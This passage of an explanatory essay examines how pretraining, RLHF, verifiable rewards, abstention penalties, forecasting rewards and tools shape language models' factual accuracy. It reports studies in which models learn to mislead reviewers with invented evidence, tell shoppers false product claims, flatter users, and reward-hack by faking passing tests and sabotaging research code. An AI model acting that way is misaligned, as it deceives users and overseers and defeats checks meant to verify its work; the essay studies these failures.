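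In the simplest of these networks, the truth signal comes from comparing two answers. The network recalls the answer it has memorised for the first subject and combines it with the answer in the text, with opposite signs. If the two match, they mostly cancel out and leave a shorter vector. A later step rescales all vectors to the same length, which turns the difference in length into a difference in direction that a linear probe can read. Ravfogel and colleagues found no sign that rescaling had this effect in Pythia, a model with 6.9 billion weights. Pythia also memorised first and its truth signal kept growing afterwards, but more gradually.

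The evidence that false statements occur together in real text is weaker. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true or certainly false. About 2% were labelled false, and two events from the same article were both labelled false about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened. If an article correctly reports that the police arrested nobody, the arrest counts as a false event. The figures are therefore little evidence of whether articles with one mistake tend to contain others.

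A bigger limitation is that these experiments define the "true" answer as the one that occurs most often with its subject in the training text. If most documents named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a network like this would presumably put "Canberra" on the false side. A truth direction can separate claims that most of the corpus supports from claims that most of it contradicts, so it is useful for catching a model that writes something at odds with what it has learned, but not a mistake that nearly everyone makes.

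### What is true and what sounds true

Most true statements also sound true, so a model could do well on ordinary tests by tracking only how plausible a statement sounds. To separate truth from plausibility, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models a list of correctly labelled easy claims, such as "The Renaissance began in Japan", which is false and sounds false. They then asked about misleading claims, such as "A day on Mercury lasts longer than a year there", which is true but sounds false, and "Frogs are reptiles", which is false but sounds true.

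They tested saved copies of OLMo3 and Apertus, two families of open models, from many points during pretraining. Even after training on trillions of tokens, the models switched back and forth between favouring what sounds true and favouring what is true, rather than moving gradually from the first to the second as one might expect.

Wen and colleagues found such switches in several other tests. In one, the examples are sums whose answers run 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model then has to work out a sum whose answer breaks the sequence. The larger OLMo3 model, with 32 billion weights, got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, none at 2.19 trillion and 81.7% at 2.21 trillion. Its loss and its scores on common benchmarks hardly changed during this period.

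If two copies of a model predict text almost equally well, but one relies on what is true and the other on what sounds true, the loss does not determine which one training produces. Wen and colleagues think that general and shallow ways of processing text compete for a limited number of weights, and that the most recent batches of training text determine which prevails. In a small experiment on the sums, they could steer the outcome by choosing the text. Larger models also reached the general solution more often, which offers some support for the view that scale helps.

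The test has a weakness, though, because every labelled example fits both "say True if the claim is true" and "say True if it sounds true", and the prompt doesn't specify which rule to follow. A model that follows the second rule may still have stored the fact about Mercury, and might give it if asked directly. The copies could differ in how they interpreted the task rather than in which facts they stored.

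### Facts that appear only once

The falsehoods discussed so far come from the training text. Kalai and colleagues proved that pretraining also produces new ones, even from error-free text, and showed roughly how many to expect. Birthdays are the clearest example because they follow no pattern and have little connection to other facts. Knowing a person's job, home town and children's names doesn't help in working out their birthday, so a model can't rely on the tendency of true statements to fit together to infer a birthday it hasn't learned.

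Suppose that a corpus contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, all correct. Of these, 80 million are about people whose birthdays appear several times. The other 20 million, or 20%, come from obituaries and similar documents, and each is about someone whose birthday appears nowhere else. The result then follows in four steps:

1. Remove one of the 100 million statements at random. There is a 20% chance that the rest of the corpus doesn't give that person's birthday. A new statement from the same kind of source is in nearly the same position as the one removed, so about 20% of new statements will be about people whose birthdays the corpus doesn't contain.
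2. For these people, training has provided no information about the date. Whatever date the model names, it has a 1 in 365 chance of being right.
3. The model will usually name one, because that is what the text does. If it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates, its loss on the actual date is 5.9 nats. If it gives "I don't know" 99% and spreads the rest over the dates, its loss is 10.5.
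4. The model is therefore wrong on about 20% × 364/365 of such statements, or 19.9%.

Step 1 is a version of Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. The number of birthdays that appear once indicates how many others don't appear at all. The model may have memorised the birthdays in the obituaries, so its errors needn't be about those people.

Kalai and colleagues reach the result by a longer route that also covers other kinds of error. Any language model can be used as a fact-checker by counting a statement as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They prove that a model's error rate in writing is at least about twice its error rate as a checker. On birthdays it has never seen, the checker is no better than chance. It gets half of that 20% wrong, so its error rate is 10%, and the model's error rate in writing is at least about 20%, as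 before.

The exact theorem says that, with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ share of statements seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of statements in the training text. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum error rate is 18.0% if δ is zero. With a million it drops below 8%, so the simple version of the rule needs a lot of data. Kalai and colleagues also describe a learning method that memorises every date it sees and guesses evenly among the rest. Its error rate would be at most 20.1% in this example, so the lower limit is close to the best that a model of this kind can do.

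The term δ measures one kind of miscalibration, the difference between how much probability the model gives to its more likely answers and how often those answers occur in the text. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, since a model with a large δ could reduce its loss by rescaling its probabilities. But a model that said "I don't know" about every unseen birthday would have a δ of 20%. The theorem would then no longer guarantee errors, and the model would make none about those birthdays. That is why OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* can say that hallucinations are not inevitable, even though OpenAI's researchers proved the theorem. A model can learn to decline to answer, but it has to learn this outside pretraining, and how developers score its answers affects whether it does.

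The theorem rests on several other assumptions:

- The facts have no pattern, so no answer gives a clue to any other.
- There is only one way to write each fact.
- The training text contains no errors.
- Questions come up in the same proportions as in the training text.

Kalai and colleagues expect more errors when the text is less clean than this or when users ask about different people. Errors should be less common when the first assumption fails, because many facts do have patterns. Someone guessing the native language of a person called Giovanni Rossi will do much better than the 1 in 365 chance of guessing a birthday. The 20% rule is therefore a good guide for birthdays, phone numbers and the page numbers of articles, but it overestimates errors for facts that a model can partly infer.

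The result is also uninformative about facts that appear many times. If no statement appears just once, as with capital cities, the minimum error rate it guarantees is zero. Yet models have often made up references to books and articles, even though publications tend to be mentioned in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these errors occur because the network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

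In experiments described in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns found that the rate of false statements rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in training. They also deliberately miscalibrated some models by giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples. In some cases this halved the number of false statements, as expected if calibration is part of the cause.

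### Which falsehoods get through

Pretraining is best at removing scattered mistakes, such as typos, wrong sums and misremembered dates. Most of the benefit arises because these mistakes differ from one another, so each wrong answer appears rarely. But the networks with 86 million weights also gave the right answer more often than it appeared in their training data. When that data contained four random errors for every correct solution, copying its frequencies would have produced the right answer 20% of the time, but the networks produced it 36% of the time.

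Learning to predict text does not filter out a falsehood that many documents repeat in the same form. The probability a model gives it depends on how often it appears, as in the Canberra calculation. When 60% of the solutions in Krestnikov's corpus followed the false rule, the smallest network gave the false solution a higher probability than the correct one in 72% of pairs. When 80% followed it, the figure was 90%. The belief that Napoleon was unusually short is an example of such a falsehood. It is the same in every version, and little else that people write about Napoleon depends on his height.

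Facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, are a separate problem. Training leaves gaps in the model's knowledge of them rather than teaching it falsehoods, and the model fills those gaps with guesses that vary. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model asked repeatedly for Kalai's birthday gave three different dates, all wrong. A user can notice this by asking several times, whereas a model that has learned a popular mistake is likely to repeat it every time.

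The hardest case to judge is a popular falsehood that clashes with a lot of other text. The claim that the Earth is flat, for example, conflicts with flight times, time zones and ships' logs, however often people repeat it. If truth has an advantage because true statements fit together, the advantage should be greatest here. Krestnikov's main experiments mostly leave this case out, because their false rules had nothing to clash with. In one variation, he added steps in which the result of a false rule had to agree with other calculations. The right answer then came out ahead in 60–71% of pairs, compared with about half without these steps. This is encouraging, but he measured only pairs, which had given him misleading results before.

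A developer could test this on the largest current models by inventing a country and adding documents about it to an ordinary pretraining run. For each of several thousand facts, half of the documents would give one answer and the other half would disagree. The disagreeing documents would give a variety of answers for one group of facts and a single shared answer for a second group. For a third group, they would also share an answer, but timetables, maps and court records elsewhere in the corpus would fit only the first half's answer.

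Each question should have about twenty possible answers, so that the researchers can add up the probability of every wrong one. When Krestnikov measured the right word's share of the probability on Wikipedia paragraphs with about 2,800 possible substitutions, even a network trained on unaltered text gave it only 5.6%. The researchers would also need to test many saved copies of the model, since Wen and colleagues showed how much two neighbouring copies can differ.

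The third group of facts would settle the question. If the answer that fits the timetables and maps gets well over 50%, and its share grows with model size, then learning to predict text favours answers that are consistent with the rest of the text, and larger models should repeat fewer popular mistakes where enough other evidence contradicts them. If its share stays at 50%, pretraining only reflects how often each answer appears, and models are right about the shape of the Earth because most people who write about it are.

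## What later training rewards

Pretraining leaves a language model prone to repeating mistakes that many documents share and guessing at facts it never learned. Later training could correct both problems because developers choose what to reward, but how closely the model follows the facts depends on how well those rewards track them. Most developers reward answers that people like and answers that pass an automatic check. Some also reward a model for admitting that it doesn't know, and a few have begun to reward forecasts that come true.

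### What people approve of

In RLHF, the score comes from the second network that predicts people's preferences, called the reward model. Developers fit its scores so that the gap between two answers matches how often people prefer one to the other:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

They then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving its probabilities away from their starting values. If β is the weight of that penalty, ideal training would multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescale the products so that they add up to 1.

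Unlike pretraining, RLHF can turn a modest majority into near-certainty. Suppose a model starts out giving Canberra and Sydney 50% each, and 60% of raters wrongly prefer Sydney. The gap in scores is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1, and the model names Sydney 98% of the time. Pretraining on documents with the same split would have left Sydney at 60%. If 60% of the raters had preferred Canberra, RLHF would have raised Canberra to 98% instead. RLHF therefore helps when most raters are right, but does more damage than pretraining when most are wrong. Developers usually stop well short of this limit, but training pushes the model towards it.

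Raters can also be wrong because they can't check the answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured both how often a model was correct and how often people thought it was. They trained a Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Reviewers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right.

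RLHF raised the share of answers that reviewers approved by 6.0 or 9.4 percentage points, depending on the reward model, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the worse case, the reviewers' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. The trained model had learned to make up supporting evidence or pick it selectively, and to give consistent arguments for wrong answers.

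The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which takes most people around 15 minutes to read, so the reviewers couldn't check the arguments properly. The experiment is therefore limited as evidence about careful experts, but it still fairly represents many chatbot users, who ask about documents because they don't want to read them.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater argued that ChatGPT is indifferent to the truth because of what its designers built it to do. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested whether RLHF increases such indifference. In a simulated shop, a customer asks for a feature such as 5G. The assistant can see the product's listing, which may confirm the feature, rule it out or not mention it. These are the shares of cases in which a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights told the customer that the product had the feature:

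| What the listing says | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three kinds of listing were equally common. When the assistant told a customer that a phone had 5G, the listing confirmed it 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. That is only slightly more than the 33% an assistant would reach by making the claim about every phone.

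Liang and colleagues also asked the model about the listing in multiple-choice form and took the probability it gave to "true" as its belief. These beliefs changed much less than its claims did, so the model had not simply lost track of the listing. The researchers measured the gap as 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between belief and claim, which is 0 when claims follow beliefs exactly and 1 when the two are unrelated. RLHF raised this index by 0.285. A model can therefore represent the truth internally and still say something else if the reward favours it.

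In this experiment, the reward was the customer's immediate satisfaction, before they could receive the phone and find out whether it had 5G. This is an extreme case of what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. Ordinary training combines approval with other aims, and the evidence against RLHF is weaker in that setting.

Researchers have usually blamed RLHF for sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested saved copies of three open models from every stage of training. They measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, how often it sides with the user's stated opinions, and how much it validates people who ask for personal advice. Training on preferences increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The models had already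 reached at least 92% of their later scores after supervised fine-tuning on sample dialogues.

That result doesn't fully rule out human approval as a cause of flattery. Developers of open models often take their sample dialogues from other chatbots that had preference training of their own, so the models could have learned to flatter from those samples.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) graded how much the answers in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In Anthropic's dataset, people preferred the answer that agreed more with the user in 35.5% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on anonymous answers, and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries.

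Some of that preference is reasonable because users are often right, but it is worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral claims, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also point out that if a dataset is full of valid claims, agreement can be rewarded for good reasons and the model can still learn that agreement is rewarded. So the effect of approval depends heavily on who the raters are, what they are asked about and whether they can find out the answer.

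### What a program can check

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a program. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), works as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at one problem, say eight.
2. The checker gives 1 to each attempt that passes and 0 to each that fails. If two pass, the average is 0.25.
3. The training program calculates how far each attempt is from the average, in standard deviations. The two successes get +1.73 and the six failures −0.58.
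4. It adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the successful attempts more probable and those of the failures less probable.

If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every attempt's score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. Facts affect this process only at step 2. For school mathematics, the checker typically compares the final answer with an answer key, so if the key is wrong, training rewards the model for giving the same wrong answer.

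Passing a check comes closest to guaranteeing truth in formal proof. In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time to solve. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that the refutation came with a proof checked by the program Lean. Computer scientists had assumed the hypothesis in many papers, so a system that only reproduced the balance of opinion in its training text would have kept supporting it. A proof checker's result doesn't depend on how many people believe a claim, and developers can use that result as a reward, as DeepMind did with AlphaProof.

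Lean checks only that a proof establishes the formal statement as written. Its mathematical library defines 1 ÷ 0 as 0, for example, so a statement that doesn't exclude division by zero may not mean what its author intended. A mathematician still has to read the statement, but it is usually far shorter than the proof.

Software tests leave a much bigger gap between what earns reward and what is correct. In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to write programs for problems that came with 34 tests on average. They based the reward only on the two easiest, because human reviewers in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program. After training, the share of its programs that reviewers approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, while the share that passed all the tests barely rose. Some programs were partly wrong but passed every test the reviewers came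 up with. They were also harder to read.

This is reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure. For a cruder example, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about some known tricks and trained it on real programming tasks that Anthropic uses in its own training. One trick is to make the program quit early with the code that signals success, so that the tests appear to have passed. The model learned to use the tricks, and it also began to behave badly in other situations, for example by trying to sabotage research code. Its reward came from events on an actual computer, which is more contact with the world than any text provides, but those events no longer depended on whether the program worked.

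### Rewards that have nothing to do with the answer

A rise in test scores doesn't prove that a model learned from the correctness of its reward. Researchers have tried rewards that need no ground truth, and *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) lists some, including agreement with the majority of the model's own attempts and even random rewards.

In a 2025 paper, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math, a mathematics model with 7 billion weights, and tested it on a standard set of competition problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29 points, rewarding answers at random raised it by 21, and rewarding wrong answers raised it by 24. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little for models from other families.

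Their explanation is that the model already had a useful habit of working through problems by writing computer code without running it. The update rule tends to strengthen whatever a model already does most, so the habit spread from about 65% of answers to more than 90%, regardless of the reward. Other researchers later found that Qwen2.5 could complete many of the test problems from their opening words, so the problems were probably in its pretraining data. On newly generated problems, they found that only correct rewards gave steady gains.

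Verifiable rewards work, as the proofs of 2026 show. But a study that reports a gain from them needs a comparison with a useless reward, because the gain may come from something the model had already learned in pretraining.

Majority voting has a different weakness because it rewards a model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is right. If a model gives the right answer in four of ten attempts and the same wrong answer in the other six, voting rewards the six wrong attempts, and training makes the mistake more frequent. The reward is therefore useful only when the model's most common answer is usually right.

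### Admitting doubt

Most checkers give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so "I don't know" scores the same as a mistake. A model that is 60% sure of an answer scores 0.6 on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining, and guessing still has the higher average score when the model is only 1% sure.

If a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3, and abstaining scores 0, a guess with a 60% chance of being right earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3, or −0.6, so the model should abstain. Guessing breaks even at 75% confidence, where p, the chance of being right, equals 3(1 − p). For a penalty of L points, the break-even confidence is L/(1 + L).

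Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, and it gives very little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. Ranked by accuracy alone, o4-mini comes out ahead, even though it made almost four times as many mistakes.

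They then tried a simple remedy on four leading models of late 2025. Each model answered every question twice and judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it said "I don't know". The table gives the average score per question, first under plain accuracy and then when a mistake cost 1 point and the question said so:

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with remedy | Score with penalty | Score with penalty and remedy |
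|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The remedy lowered every model's score under the usual scoring and raised it under the stated penalty. A developer who chooses between versions by accuracy would therefore reject the remedy. Kalai and colleagues recommend adding such stated penalties, which they call open rubrics, to the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for hallucination.

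Without the remedy, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for a mistake was 3 or 9 points, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, although the instructions made answering worthwhile only above that level. Either the models' estimates of their own uncertainty were wrong, or those estimates didn't properly affect whether they answered.

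Instructions alone didn't solve the problem, but training can do more. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave a model +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose the model tries a question twice, abstaining once and answering wrongly once. Under a right-or-wrong reward, both attempts get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward, abstaining scores above the average of the two, so training makes it more likely.

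They trained a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights on one set of questions and tested it on four. These are its average results without access to any documents:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |

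Training with the right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers, but the model stopped saying "I don't know". With the three-way reward, the rate of correct answers was 5.7 points lower and the rate of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower, so the model avoided about seven and a half mistakes for each right answer it gave up. That trade-off makes sense for a pharmacist, but perhaps not for someone playing a quiz. When the model had retrieved documents to read, training with the three-way reward led to more right answers and far fewer wrong ones than the original model gave.

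A fixed reward gives a wrong guess the same score as a confident mistake. *CalibraRL* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) subtracts from the reward half the squared difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, where confidence is the average probability the model gave to the tokens of its answer. A wrong answer at 90% confidence then scores −1.41, and one at 30% scores −1.05. The reward for declining to answer depends on the model's six other attempts at the question, and is 0.44 if one of them was right and −0.44 if five were.

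On average, this produced a higher share of right answers among those given than TruthRL did, and it reduced the models' calibration error by 30.8% from its level before training. On one standard set of questions, however, the Llama model mostly became more cautious. It gave wrong answers to about 12% of questions, compared with 19% under TruthRL's reward, but its right answers also fell, from about 34% to 27%. The gain was clearer for a second model, Qwen2.5, which gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones on a set of questions that require combining several documents.

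These rewards discourage a model from guessing when it is unsure, but they give it no new evidence about the questions it declines. They would also do little about a popular mistake that the model repeats confidently. Training can penalise that mistake only if the answer key gives the correct answer.

### Forecasts that events settle

Sutton complained that a language model predicts what a forecaster would write but gets no feedback from whether it rained. Several groups now train models on real outcomes. They give a model a question about an event, let it read only material published before a cutoff date, and ask for a probability. Once the outcome is known, they use it to determine the reward.

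A common reward is based on the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25, and certainty that it will happen scores 0.30. A model therefore does best by reporting the true chance. The pretraining loss works the same way, except that the best prediction is the frequency of a word in the text rather than the frequency of an event.

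*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training on 10,000 real questions and 90,000 synthetic ones. The best system, which combined seven training runs, reached a Brier score of 0.190 and beat much larger models. It made a 10% return in simulated bets on the prediction market Polymarket. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 32 billion weights. Training improved its Brier score by 27% and halved its calibration error, and it outperformed a model from the same family with seven times as many weights.

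A model can also learn to look for evidence. In *Do Your Own Research* (2026), a model searched the web while training on more than 2,100 settled Polymarket questions. Its calibration improved by 30–40%, and it learned to make fewer search attempts per question, 2.25 instead of 3.8. On 265 test questions, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, scoring 0.254 to Opus's 0.256 on a version of the Brier score, and cost about a twentieth as much to run.

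Prediction markets offer a limited number of questions, so *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes how to generate more from daily news. A model can answer these questions in its own words instead of choosing from a list of possible outcomes.

This work shows that a language model can learn from what happens. The events change the model's weights, which makes it less likely to repeat bad predictions. The work only partly meets Sutton's larger demand. The model only watches, so it never learns what its own actions would cause. The events are usually over before training starts, so researchers have to keep later reports out of the searches. When training ends, the weights freeze as usual.

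In chemistry and biology, laboratory results could supply a similar reward, and the system could choose the experiment. Periodic Labs, founded in 2025, set out to build automated laboratories for this purpose. But an experiment may take days to produce a single result, while a program can check thousands of calculations in that time.

### Where there is a usable signal, and how far its benefits spread

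Mathematics has the best training signal, because a proof checker is fast and almost impossible to fool. Programming has a good one wherever the tests cover what users need. For elections, prices and the weather, the signal comes from real events, but it is late and noisy. An event may not happen even if a forecaster was right to give it a 70% chance.

Developers can easily score answers about established facts against an answer key, but the key is itself a document and can be wrong. Scoring against a key based on the old textbooks that listed 48 human chromosomes would have penalized a model for answering 46. Questions about the causes of a war, the effects of a policy over fifty years or whether to leave a job have no answer key and no early result to check, so developers rely mostly on raters' approval.

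These subjects could still benefit if good habits learned on the others carry over, and there is some evidence that they do. Wei and colleagues trained their model only on factual questions, yet on school mathematics problems its wrong answers fell from 16.3% to 12.7% and its right answers rose slightly. An older method, which teaches a model by example to say "I don't know", made the model too reluctant to answer outside its training subject, and it declined 91.3% of the mathematics problems. In CalibraRL's results, a model trained on trivia gave more right answers than wrong ones on another set of simple factual questions, but slightly more wrong than right on questions that required several documents.

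Honesty under social pressure seems not to come free with accuracy. Two of the open models that Yang and colleagues tested went through a stage of verifiable rewards after their preference training. Their sycophancy scores before and after it were:

| Test | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a right answer when the user objects | OLMo 3 | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| | Tülu 3 | 45.1% | 45.7% |
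| Sides with the user's opinion | OLMo 3 | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| | Tülu 3 | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Validates the user in personal advice | OLMo 3 | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| | Tülu 3 | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Five of the six scores rose, most of them slightly. The models are small, and the comparison can't show that the verifiable rewards caused the increases. But if learning to solve problems correctly made a model more faithful to the facts in general, the scores should have fallen.

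Skills probably carry over to new subjects more than honesty does, because the same skill is useful in many subjects. A model that learned careful arithmetic from automatic checks could repeat Delbrück's calculation and reject Herodotus's figure for the Persian army, even though no checker had scored it on ancient history. It could not work out how many men Xerxes brought, and if it made up a plausible number, most raters could not tell.

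## What ties an answer to the facts when a model is in use

Many of the questions people ask chatbots have answers that a web page, a calculation or a camera could supply, so developers connect models to search engines, code interpreters and image inputs. An answer's accuracy depends heavily on which of these tools the model has and whether it uses them. Tools wouldn't settle a question like the size of Xerxes' army, because nobody can count it now.

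### The price of diesel

Suppose a driver asks a model what diesel costs at the nearest filling station. A model without access to current data was trained on thousands of fuel prices, all from before its knowledge cutoff. It can decline to answer or give a typical figure, such as €1.60 a litre. Either way, its response would be the same if the station had raised its price this morning.

With retrieval, the model can copy today's figure of €1.62 if the station reports its prices to a comparison site. But according to Reynolds, a search can fail to supply the fact because the index may be out of date, the software may cut a document in half, or the search may match the wording of a question and miss its content. The driver might then get last week's price, a column of figures without the heading "diesel", or the price at another station with a similar name. Any of these answers could come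 with a link, which would make it look better supported than a guess.

Code execution makes arithmetic reliable, but the result still depends on the numbers the model supplies. Filling a 50-litre tank at €1.62 a litre costs €81. If the model uses last week's price of €1.55, the program gives €77.50, which is the wrong cost even though the arithmetic is correct. A program can fetch the current price from the station's data feed, but the fact then comes from the feed.

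A photograph of the station's sign is the most direct evidence, if the driver took it today. The model may still misread a digit or pick the petrol price. The photograph also can't show whether the pump delivers a full litre for each litre charged, which an inspector tests with a calibrated container.

Code execution is much more useful if the question is why a program crashes. On its own, a model can list common causes. A search may find other people who got the same error message, perhaps from an older version of the software. Running the program produces the actual error, and the model can test a suspected cause by changing one line and running it again. Code execution fails if the program crashes only on a customer's computer and the model runs it elsewhere.

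### What models recall without search

When a model answers from its weights alone, its accuracy depends on how much it has stored and how often it declines questions whose answers it hasn't stored. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), from the independent AI testing company Artificial Analysis, measures both with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software. A model's net score is the percentage it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, with no penalty for declining.

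When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test that November, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads with 67, although Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy. Fable 5.2 gets 79% of the questions right. The difference between 79 and 67 means it gets about 12% wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the remaining 9% or so. When it doesn't give the right answer, it therefore gives a wrong one more than half the time.

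Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives a wrong answer in only 4% of such cases. That figure is hard to interpret without the model's accuracy, because a model can reach a low rate by declining to answer almost every question. LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, has a rate of 8%. Knowing more doesn't necessarily make a model guess less, and the leading models have often been better at knowing facts than at holding back guesses. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 came first in recall in June 2026 but fifteenth at avoiding false answers.

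Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked six open models with 7 to 12 billion weights about things that don't exist, so any description was wrong. They made 62,411 terms and names, such as "pericline circuit" and "Dock Hill miners' strike", by recombining pieces of real ones, and kept only those that appeared nowhere in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. The models failed to decline 33.4% of the time when asked what the thing meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed.

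Results for individual models varied widely around the averages. Gemma 3 answered 73.3% of all the questions as if the thing were real, while Llama 3.1 did so for only 7.3%, though it also tended to decline questions about real things. Larger and newer models had the same weakness. On a sample of the invented terms, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash failed to decline 6.3% of the questions about existence and 41.6% of those about meaning.

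A model may define a term that it would have rejected if the user had asked whether the term was real. One would expect this from text prediction, since a question about what a word means is usually followed by a definition. When asked where the invented "Delta Air train crash" took place, Gemma 3 answered North Tarrytown, New York. Jung and Gonen also read 64 responses in which a model declined to answer, and found false claims about related things in 11 of them.

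Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often decline these questions, probably because the search finds nothing. They didn't measure how often this happens. They expect search to help less with rare terms that are real, in languages with little text online, and in places such as hospitals where privacy rules may prevent a search.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers install ready-made packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register a package under that name and wait for somebody to install it.

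In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) tested five models without search on about 40,000 programming requests each and checked the packages in their answers against both registries. Invented packages accounted for between 3.63% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.02% (GPT-5.4-mini) of all package mentions. In a 2024 study that used the same requests, the best model's rate was 3.59%, and the averages were 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open models. The one open model in the new study, DeepSeek V3.2, had a rate of 4.80%, so the best open models have caught up with commercial ones, but the best rate has hardly changed in two years.

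None of the five models is among the newest, and GPT-5.4-mini ran with its reasoning set to the minimum. The requests have been public since January 2025, so some of the models may have trained on them, which would make the rates look better than they are.

A search of the package registry would easily catch an invented name, but only while the name is unregistered. About six months later, 25 of the 2,282 names the models invented had been registered, at least one of them with malware. Once a name is registered, a program that only checks whether the package exists will approve it, even if the package is unsafe or doesn't do what the programmer needs.

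Stale records distorted Churilov's own results. The first three versions of the paper compared the names with package lists from 2025, and so counted some new packages as invented. The fourth version, from November 2026, used the live registries and stopped counting the names that programmers use inside their code as package names. These changes and some smaller corrections lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

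### Checks that repeat the error

Asking a second model would often fail to catch an invented package, because all five models invented 104 of the same names. These are fewer than 5% of the different invented names, but they account for 42% of the times that a model mentioned a package that didn't exist (2,699 of 6,363). Churilov suggests that the models learned the same informal names from the same tutorials, or extended the same naming habits too far. A vote among models works much like pretraining, in that it removes scattered mistakes but leaves shared ones in place.

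Asking the same model to check itself has a similar limit. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) trained six small models to say "I'm not sure" when they gave their own answer a low probability. The training used no outside information about which answers were right. It reduced the error rate among the answers that a Llama model with 8 billion weights still gave from 44.5% to 16.4%, but the model then answered only 38% of the questions. Across the study, the largest group of remaining errors was wrong answers to which the models gave a high probability, which made up 36% of all items. The method can't catch these because it flags only low-probability answers.

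A self-check can therefore be useful, and it takes little compute. But like rewarding a model for abstaining, it does little to stop the model from repeating a common misconception that it learned well.

### When the evidence is in the prompt

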